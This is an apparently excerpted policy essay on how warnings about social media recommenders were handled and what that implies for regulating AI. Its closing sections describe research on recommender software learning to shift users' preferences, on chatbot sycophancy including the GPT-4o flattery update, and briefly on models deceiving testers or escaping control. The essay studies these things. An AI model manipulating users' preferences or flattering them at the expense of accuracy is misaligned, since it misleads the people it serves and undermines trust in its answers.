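Suppose critics publish 100 warnings, 20 of which come true, and later writers remember half of the true ones but only a tenth of the false ones. Those writers will remember ten true warnings and eight false ones, so the critics will seem to have been right 56% of the time instead of 20%.

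Other kinds of selection can make critics look worse than they were. Pariser's failed prediction is famous partly because so many researchers tested it. A warning that leads a company to fix a problem may later look like a false alarm, and this may have happened to Chaslot's. Hindsight bias can make critics look better, because whoever scores the warnings already knows what happened and can easily read a vague sentence from 1995 as a description of Facebook.

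The Pew and Elon surveys avoid part of this problem because the organizers fixed the wording in advance and counted everyone's answers. But the organizers still chose the questions, and Vogels and colleagues picked the eight predictions they looked back on in 2020.

A fairer test would use predictions collected without regard to which came true. Students at Elon University gathered more than 4,000 predictions about the internet by more than 1,000 people, mostly from 1990 to 1995. Researchers could draw 200 of these at random, remove the names, and have one group of judges write down what would make each prediction correct before another group checked what happened. That would give a success rate for early predictions about the internet, though probably few of the 200 would concern software that decides what people see.

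## Why the warnings changed so little

A warning's accuracy had little effect on whether anyone acted on it. The activists in Myanmar were right, but by the end of 2015 Facebook still had only four reviewers who read Burmese. Pariser's main prediction failed, but in 2013 an expert panel worried about filter bubbles proposed letting users turn off personalization, and EU law now gives them that option.

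Companies and legislators had different reasons for not acting. Managers at Facebook and YouTube could change a ranking formula without anyone's permission and had the best evidence of its effects. Legislators lacked that evidence, and in the United States it was unclear how far, if at all, they could regulate a feed.

### Why the companies kept their formulas

The usual explanation is advertising revenue. An article in ProMarket argues that because a few ad-funded firms dominate social media, they have little reason to adopt feed designs that would serve users better. This fits Zuckerberg's unwillingness to accept a real loss of "meaningful social interactions" in return for less false content.

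Revenue explains other cases less well. YouTube cut its recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, and in one internal test Facebook earned more from a chronological feed. Netflix, which sold subscriptions, also measured success by whether people watched. Managers seem to have defended engagement partly because they judged their products by it, even when it did not bring in more money.

Revenue is an even weaker explanation for Myanmar, where neglect of a small, distant market is a more likely reason. If a Burmese-speaking reviewer cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), Facebook could have hired 60 of them for $3 million a year without changing its ranking.

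### Why legislators doubted the critics

Meßmer and Degeling (2023) write in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that policymakers long failed to deal with social media and that the opacity of its algorithms made the effects on society hard to understand. The platforms did tend to make changes after publicity. YouTube announced its new policy ten months after Tufekci's article, and Facebook stopped recommending political groups about six months after the press reported Monica Lee's finding on extremist groups.

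But lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. Haugen's documents became public in 2021. Two years later, the text of Section 230, the main American law on platforms' liability, had changed little since Congress passed it in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023).

The research available to legislators was also reassuring. A legislator who read the studies of news exposure published by 2015 could fairly conclude that Pariser had exaggerated. But those studies did not examine riots or teenagers' body image, and Facebook's employees had written the most direct one using data that outsiders could not check.

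Critics of new media also had a poor record. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) describes how such panics repeat. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the alarm but leave the search for solutions to scientists. Scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they have useful answers, the public starts worrying about a newer technology.

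Several governments behaved much as Orben describes. The European panel of 2013 asked for long-term studies, and the FTC's staff took more than three years to publish their findings from questions the agency sent to companies in December 2020. But a history of panics does not always make legislators cautious, as the comics laws show. That history is also weaker evidence of false alarms than it seems, because on Orben's account people stopped worrying about radio even though research never settled the question.

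Most earlier panics were about children, whereas Sunstein and Pariser worried about citizens. In 2026, it was harm to children that cost Meta billions of dollars and led it to change its apps. Warnings that resembled an old panic may have had a better chance of persuading juries and politicians.

Social media also had a good reputation in 2011. Pariser's book came out three months after the fall of Mubarak, whose government had shut off the internet to stop the protests, so it was an awkward time to propose restrictions on Facebook. British MPs began their inquiry only in 2017, after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election had damaged that reputation. The change in reputation helps explain what politicians did, but not why Facebook's managers rejected proposals from their own staff after 2016.

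Finally, many critics gave legislators nothing to enact. Lanier wanted people to change their attitude to software, Pariser appealed to engineers' consciences, and Zittrain opposed a law against the practice he warned about. Concrete proposals had more effect, though slowly. YouTube rejected Zunger's proposal for a category of videos it would host but not recommend, then later adopted a very similar policy. The European panel's proposed off switch took nine years to become law.

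Even a good proposal needs an official whose job is to consider it. In *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, Napoli and Adi list the lack of a dedicated regulator among the failures of social media governance, along with faith in self-regulation and a habit of putting innovation first. The FTC's record supports their point, since the agency's main dispute with Facebook for most of the 2010s was about privacy.

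### Section 230 and free speech

American companies also had little reason to fear lawsuits over their recommendations. Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn a 1995 ruling that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post. The law protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information someone else supplied. The dispute over recommenders is whether picking a post for a particular user is still just publishing another person's information.

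In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorism and their families argued that Facebook had helped terrorists by suggesting friends and content. Two of the three appeal judges held that arranging other people's material is what publishers do, with or without an algorithm. Chief Judge Katzmann disagreed, reasoning that Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people" and that when it suggested a person or a page, it was sending the user its own message.

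The Ninth Circuit agreed with the majority that year in a case about a message board that had allegedly connected a user with a drug dealer, and again in 2021 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, about Islamic State videos on YouTube. The Supreme Court agreed to review *Gonzalez* but disposed of it on 18 May 2023 without interpreting Section 230. Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* explains that the Court did so because it had found in a companion case against Twitter that similar facts did not support a claim under the terrorism statute. The Congressional Research Service reported that October that no court had yet held a platform liable for recommending content with an algorithm.

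A ruling on free speech then opened a way around Section 230's immunity. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's expression when it compiles posts using its own editorial judgment. Weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit applied the same idea against a platform. TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl a video of people choking themselves until they passed out, and she died imitating it. The judges reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own speech, Section 230 does not cover it, because the law shields platforms only from liability for what others say.

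A company that argues its feed expresses its own views therefore strengthens its case against regulation but weakens its immunity from lawsuits. *Moody* also left open the status of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", which nearly describes engagement ranking. Courts have not agreed on an answer. The Ninth Circuit still treated recommendations as publishing when it ruled against the Rohingya refugees in April 2026.

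Legislators who want to directly regulate feeds face the same uncertainty. A California law, SB 976, bars children from personalized feeds without a parent's consent and limits them to an hour a day by default. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block it. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the decision protects a website's choice to remove a post but not its choice to recommend one. The following month, the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment covers judgments about how to compile messages, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of curation invites government control over what people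 can say and read. The worry is serious because an official who can order a company to demote divisive posts may decide that criticism of the government is divisive.

Section 230 probably also helped keep evidence hidden, because plaintiffs never get to demand internal records when a judge dismisses a case at the start. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the law provides a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit. Meta therefore could not immediately appeal a lower court's decision to let a case go ahead. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small websites will now face long and expensive litigation before they can get weak claims dismissed.

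Repealing the immunity would not have made most suits succeed, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court voted four to three to dismiss claims brought by survivors and victims' relatives over a 2022 shooting in Buffalo (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The gunman, a white man who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, had killed ten Black people. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority held that the murders were not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms, and it did not rely on Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points out that the ruling is narrow. The majority limited it to cases where the alleged addiction harmed someone other than the plaintiffs,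 and one of the four judges had "little doubt" that a young user could connect a platform's design with harm to her own mental health.

American law also cannot explain what happened elsewhere. Britain and the EU have neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment, yet the EU passed its main law on social media recommenders only in 2022, and Britain only in 2023. Section 230 did not discourage Facebook from removing hateful posts in Myanmar either, since it protects companies that take down objectionable material in good faith.

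### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can act without proving that a recommendation harmed a particular person. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create for individuals and society, and undergo independent audits.

Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that the law lacked guidelines for these audits, so companies might use them to make existing practices look legitimate. They proposed turning each broad risk into a hypothesis that auditors could test, for example that a young adult in a personal crisis will see too much material about self-harm in a recommended timeline. Auditors could rule this out more easily than a vague risk such as "harm to well-being".

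The Act also lets approved researchers request companies' internal data, but the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, though not for how it ranks content. In July 2026 the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook broke the law through addictive features, including personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

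The finding closest to the old warnings came that November. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more users interact with videos about sadness or body image, the more such videos TikTok recommends, and that these "rabbit holes" can damage their mental health. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the software treats such viewing as a positive sign of interest. Ekstrand and Willemsen had made much the same objection to recommenders ten years earlier. TikTok disputes the preliminary finding and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

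### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to control while it is young, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, so changing it means changing them too. This problem might seem to excuse everyone involved.

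The early half of the dilemma fits recommenders well. In 2001 Sunstein could not have told Congress which formula to restrict, because Facebook did not exist. The later half fits only partly. In 2020 Facebook could still change the weights in its ranking formula overnight, and did. But everything around the formula had become harder to change, such as the habits of publishers and parties that had learned to provoke people, and the accounts users had followed because a feed suggested them.

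Time alone did not bring knowledge, either. Facebook's researchers knew things in 2016 that the public learned in 2020, and after more than fifteen years of engagement ranking, researchers still disagree about its effect on polarization. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that the tension between knowledge and control is more than a matter of ignorance coming first and knowledge later.

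The table below gives estimates of when each harm was known well enough to act on. A harm met that standard once people who could reduce it had evidence specific enough to justify a change that took fairly few resources and was easy to reverse.

| Harm | When, and on what evidence | Who knew | What they could still have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of opposing views | Never; the studies of 2010 to 2016 counted against it | – | – |
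| Incitement in Myanmar | July 2014, when a riot followed months of complaints | Facebook | Burmese-speaking reviewers and simpler reporting, three years before the massacres |
| Growth of extremist groups | 2016, Lee's presentation | Facebook | Group recommendations |
| Promotion of conspiracy videos | Early 2018, audits and press tests | YouTube and the public | Recommendations of borderline videos |
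| Faster spread of false stories | 2018, the study of Twitter's retweets | The public | The weight that feeds give to predicted shares |
| Rewards for provocative posts | November 2018, Zuckerberg's note and the check on BuzzFeed's complaint | Facebook, and partly the public | The weights on comments and reshares |
| Harm to some teenage girls | 2019, the slide on body image | Meta | Time limits, notifications, like counts and beauty filters |
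| Partisan hostility | 2025–26, experiments that reordered feeds | The public | The order of posts, for a small benefit |

Some of these dates are debatable. A cautious manager might have wanted a comparison with ordinary groups before acting on Lee's figure, but the comparison would have taken weeks rather than years. The YouTube date marks when people knew that the site recommended conspiracy videos, not when they knew that the videos radicalized anyone.

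Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A platform could have followed this advice by permanently leaving a random 1% of users on a chronological feed and publishing each year how they compared with other users. The comparison would not have measured effects on political parties and publishers, but it would have shown much earlier how ranking affected individual users.

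### Which warnings it was reasonable to ignore

Suppose a senator in 2011 thinks that one in ten alarms about a new medium is justified. If the medium is harmful, there is a 90% chance that someone will publish a book like Pariser's. If it is harmless, the chance is still 50%, because new media always have critics. Once the book appears, the senator's estimate should rise to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

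These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning without much evidence should not change an informed person's mind much. At 17%, the senator could reasonably vote against a law on how websites select news. Such a law would probably have targeted the wrong thing anyway. In 2011 the critics wanted people to see more opposing views, and later experiments suggest that this does little to reduce hostility.

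The same 17% could justify a more modest measure, such as funding independent research or requiring companies to share some data with researchers. Sharing data still has risks, because Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic researcher. Full precaution would require companies to prove a technology harmless before using it. Orben considers this extreme because it ignores the technology's benefits.

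This defence applies to legislators until about 2016 and to most of the warnings about filter bubbles, but not to Facebook in Myanmar. Hiring more reviewers there would have been worth the small cost even if the activists had greatly overestimated the danger.

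## What the episode implies for acting on forecasts about AI

Recommenders come up in debates about AI for two main reasons. Some computer scientists see them as an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong objective, an argument that depends on what the software did to people. Some policy writers think governments waited too long to act on recommenders, and fear a repeat with AI. That argument depends on what anyone could have done in time.

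### A machine with the wrong objective

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want instead of a flawed substitute. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used social media as an example. He argued that software rewarded for clicks would do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to learn what users like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The consequences he listed included a resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO.

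The claim that engagement is a flawed substitute for what people want is well supported, and Facebook's surveys of its own users suggested as much in 2018. The claim that software learned to change people to make them more predictable is much bolder. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes Russell's passage and asks for proof. The post accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that changing people is hard, and that a system would gain far less from making someone more predictable than from showing them what they already like. It also points out that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch its next ten videos, and so become more predictable, without any change in what they want.

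In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders were a good place to practise alignment. Billions of users supply feedback, and hostile governments and spammers constantly try to manipulate the software, so researchers would soon learn which methods work. They guessed, with very low confidence, that fixing recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for far more capable AI. To estimate the direct harm, they started from the roughly 2.4 billion hours a day that people spent on such services, equal to 100 million people using them around the clock. They assumed that better recommendations could improve that time by 1%, which would be worth a million years of healthy life every year.

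Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Vendrov and Nixon had given little evidence of any problem. Shah argued that without knowing what is wrong, nobody can tell whether a change will help or do harm. Shah also doubted that practice on recommenders would carry over to advanced AI, where the main worry is a system that makes plans in situations its designers never saw. Recommenders mostly repeat what has worked before. Vendrov and Nixon conceded the first point in a note added in October 2021, which called the evidence of concrete harm "quite weak and speculative", but they kept their argument about practice.

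### How software could learn to change its users

The theory behind Russell's claim is sounder than the evidence for it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike observed that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users. It might drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or alter the interests of those who stay. Whether it learns to do so depends on how far into the future its training counts the effects of its choices.

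They demonstrated this with a simple test. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is ordinarily zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always guesses zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A program that keeps guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an expected squared error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

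Ordinary training corrects the program after every round. Within that round the trick only adds 0.25 to the error, so the program does not learn it. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer process that ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this process, programs often did learn the trick, because those that happened to use it had lower errors when they were compared. In a simulated news service, the same outer process produced faster and larger changes in readers' interests. Because the researchers built the simulation so that articles change interests, it shows that a training method can exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

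Engagement ranking usually resembles ordinary training, since it predicts the user's next reaction to each post. Russell's mechanism is more plausible with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans report in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning.

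Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a system that maximizes clicks over many rounds can get more of them by changing users' opinions, even though it cannot measure those opinions directly. Two students, Alice and Bob, might both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on hidden opinions as well as on the record, and articles can change those opinions. When Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated this, the software consistently learned to polarize its artificial users early on, because polarized users clicked more reliably afterwards.

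Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to measure such changes before a company switches to a new recommender. They compare the user's preferences with those the same user would have developed if the recommendations had been random:

D = the sum over time of E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ*]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ describes her preferences by then, and uₜ* describes the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. Suppose a woman now values the conspiracy videos she picks at 0.9 each, but would have valued them at 0.2 with random recommendations. Each video adds 0.7 to D. If a man would have come to love cooking anyway, the cooking videos he picks add nothing. D counts any change in preferences, so a woman who came to love opera because of the recommender would score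 as badly as the one watching conspiracy videos.

In simulations, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences toward the same point. A recommender that looked only one step ahead had a weaker version of the same effect. Software can therefore change people's preferences even if nothing in its training rewards the change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

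The 2023 experiment on X, in which the ranked feed shifted some users' opinions, comes fairly close to measuring the effect Russell describes. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether those users became easier to predict, or whether the software had learned to cause the shift. The bots that followed YouTube's suggestions mostly ended up with less partisan videos, the opposite of what Russell's account implies.

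Recommenders are a good example of software pursuing a flawed objective, but a weak example of software that has learned to manipulate people. They also differ from the usual alignment problem because the objective was partly a management decision. Better alignment methods would not have helped while Facebook's managers preferred to keep their formula despite having reason to think it rewarded provocative posts.

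### Should governments wait for evidence?

In 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security) that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They were especially worried about advertising inside chatbots, because users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had named a product on its merits or because the manufacturer had paid. They wanted transparency rules, stronger antitrust enforcement, a right to move personal data between services, and publicly run AI. Napoli and Adi argue that generative AI needs a dedicated regulator too.

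Schneier and Sanders were too confident when they wrote that this time "we know it's all coming". They supported their account of the damage partly with a survey in which Americans blamed social media for polarization, which is evidence of what Americans believe. The experiments suggest a smaller effect on typical users. We also can't tell from a single famous episode how often alarms about a new technology prove justified, since a sceptic could cite the alarm over comic books as one that didn't.

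The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. In the case of recommenders, a law against filter bubbles in 2011 would have come too early, while Facebook acted too late in Myanmar.

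Many people in the AI debate favour waiting, at least before passing strict laws. In 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers wrote that governments should require strong evidence for policies that commit them heavily.

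Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold most of it and publish what suits them. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Their best argument is that companies have an incentive not to record dangers. Lawyers advise against putting them in writing because a plaintiff may later obtain the document. Meta's own studies of teenagers became evidence in the cases against it, and a rival could conclude that it is safer not to study teenagers at all. A law that requires every developer to assess and document risks removes the advantage of avoiding such studies.

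Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what a developer may do from rules about how it must do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is an example of the first kind and a required nutrition label is an example of the second. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind, but argue that it is a reason to adopt the second. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute to study AI risks.

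Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They fairly criticize five of the seventeen researchers for having industry ties that their article did not disclose. But people can demand evidence in bad faith and still be right that it is missing, and a demand for better evidence about comic books or filter bubbles would have been reasonable. Casper and colleagues also treat paperwork as almost no burden, but reports can become a ritual, as Meßmer and Degeling feared audits under the Digital Services Act would.

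California moved toward their position after the veto. In June 2025, a panel of experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with "trust but verify" as its motto, having released a draft for public comment in March (Governor of California, 2025). According to *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the panel favoured policies that generate evidence, such as third-party audits and adverse-event reports, and used the histories of tobacco, climate change and the internet to argue for acting early. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries similarly asked governments to set up reporting by the leading developers.

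Arvind Narayanan, whose account of engagement ranking appeared earlier, and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of its probability meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm of any kind. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would create single points of failure and keep useful tools from the people who defend computer networks. But they support incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which are also on Casper and colleagues' list. The two sides disagree mainly about restrictions that would do a lot of harm if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

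### A rule for acting on an uncertain warning

Arithmetic can show why people with such different views of AI agree on reporting. A government should act on a warning if

p × A > C

where p is the probability that the harm is real, A is the loss that the measure would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the measure. This is close to Judge Hand's formula for negligence, except that A counts only the part of the loss that the measure would prevent. Dividing C by A gives the probability above which the measure is worth its cost.

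The following figures are invented. They concern a technology that would do $100 billion of damage if the warning is right.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if the harm is real | Worth it if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Public disclosure of objectives and test results | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Data access for outside researchers | $100 million | $4 billion | 2.5% |
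| Ten-year ban | $40 billion | $80 billion | 50% |

The imaginary senator of 2011, who gave Pariser's kind of warning a 17% chance of being right, should support the first three measures and oppose the ban, which would cost $40 billion to avoid an expected loss of $13.6 billion. The senator does not need a precise estimate, because any estimate from 3% to 45% would lead to the same four decisions.

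The table understates the value of the cheap measures because the information they produce can improve the later decision about a ban. If the harm is real, the ban gains $80 billion and costs $40 billion, a net benefit of $40 billion. If the reports and data soon settled whether the technology was harmful, the senator could ban it only if it was. That would be worth 17% of $40 billion, or $6.8 billion, about 50 times the combined cost of the three measures. Evidence is rarely so clear, and researchers still disagree about recommenders, but even a one-in-ten chance of a clear answer would be worth $680 million.

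Being able to reverse a ban also lowers the probability of harm needed to justify it. Suppose the ban costs $4 billion a year, and that after three years the government will know whether the harm is real and lift the ban if it is not. A mistaken ban then costs $12 billion instead of $40 billion. The condition becomes 80p > 40p + 12(1 − p), and the threshold drops from 50% to 23%. This assumes that officials do lift the ban, and that they can learn whether the technology is harmful while nobody may use it.

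The rule does not always favour modest measures. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and the same ban would prevent 80% of it, the ban would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.05%. People who think AI might kill everyone reason this way, and the arithmetic is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because no one has a reliable method for distinguishing a 1 in 2,000 danger from a 1 in 20,000 danger. The objection hardly affects incident reports, which are worth their cost across nearly the whole range of estimates.

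Giving outsiders access to data has few downsides only if the terms are good. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) draws on researchers' trouble with the platforms' access programmes to recommend lasting access, permission to publish, protection of users' privacy, and legal "safe harbors" so that companies cannot sue people for legitimate research. Looser terms could lead to another Cambridge Analytica and do far more harm than is assumed in the table.

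### Chatbots that flatter their users

Forecasters did better with a second case, chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. Many developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback might improve its score by altering people's preferences. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the word "sycophants" for AI models that learn to win approval at the expense of what people need. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found in 2022 that larger models more often repeated users' opinions back to them, and in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

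These warnings named the mechanism and could have been proved wrong, and the later ones included measurements. OpenAI still released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising foolish business plans and a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

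Facebook's 2018 ranking change went wrong in much the same way, doing well on the company's metrics while users complained. But Facebook took about two years to reduce the weight of the "angry" reaction. OpenAI could act within days because anyone could see the flattery by typing a question, while the effects of a ranking formula show up only across many feeds. OpenAI's quick fix also dealt with an extreme case, and a chatbot that agreed with its users slightly too often would cause no such outcry.

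Schneier and Sanders warned in 2024 that people would treat an AI assistant as a friend and mistakenly trust its discretion. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, describe lawsuits over such attachments, including one against Character.AI by the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. They write that most legal experts do not expect Section 230 to protect chatbots, which produce their own text. Plaintiffs should therefore get further than they did against Facebook, though they still have to prove causation. Carozza and Nossel sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, and they recommend similar outside oversight. They criticize OpenAI's new council on mental health because its advice is not binding and all but one of its members live in North America.

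Regulators reacted to companion chatbots sooner than they had to social media. In September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. It had taken eleven years to ask social media companies comparable questions. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly to take a break. Neither measure limits how far a company may train a chatbot to please people. Meta's settlement similarly leaves ranking mostly alone.

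Companies may have less motive to maximize the use of chatbots than of feeds. Appel noted in 2024 that the leading AI companies relied mostly on subscriptions, and that a chatbot usually gives one answer and stops, whereas a feed continues as long as the user scrolls. But Netflix shows that a subscription business can pursue engagement too. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it labels them and keeps them separate from the answers, which makes them less insidious than what Schneier and Sanders feared.

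### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is spreading faster than social media did. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, adds that social media mainly spread what people had posted, while advanced AI systems produce material and take actions themselves. A proposal about AI that took nine years to become law, as the European panel's off switch did, would apply to systems very unlike those it was written for. But laws made in haste can be blunt, and Vykhrest gives Germany's law on illegal online speech, passed in response to a crisis, as an example.

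Mistakes with AI may also be harder to undo. Facebook and OpenAI could reverse their changes quickly because the software ran on their own computers. A company that has let people download a model cannot take it back. This strengthens the case for testing models before release. But CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the international report, cautions that such tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use.

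Forecasts about recommenders mostly concerned familiar harms, such as riots, rumours and unhappy teenagers, and researchers could test them by giving some users a different feed. Nobody can run that kind of experiment on the claim that a very capable AI would escape human control. Researchers can look for smaller failures, such as a model deceiving its testers, but they have to judge how much these reveal about a large failure outside the laboratory. The recommender critics' experience suggests caution, because Maes and Pariser were right about a mechanism but overestimated its effect. An AI forecaster who is right about a mechanism can also overestimate its effect, or underestimate it.

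Some governments also already require AI developers to report on safety, whereas in 2011 no law required Facebook to tell anyone what its ranking did. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which followed the expert panel's report, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

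These laws contain several of the cheap measures in the table, but the California one covers catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gradually made millions of people more gullible would not qualify. Most of the harms that critics attributed to recommenders were gradual in this way, and no single day's events at Facebook would have triggered a report.
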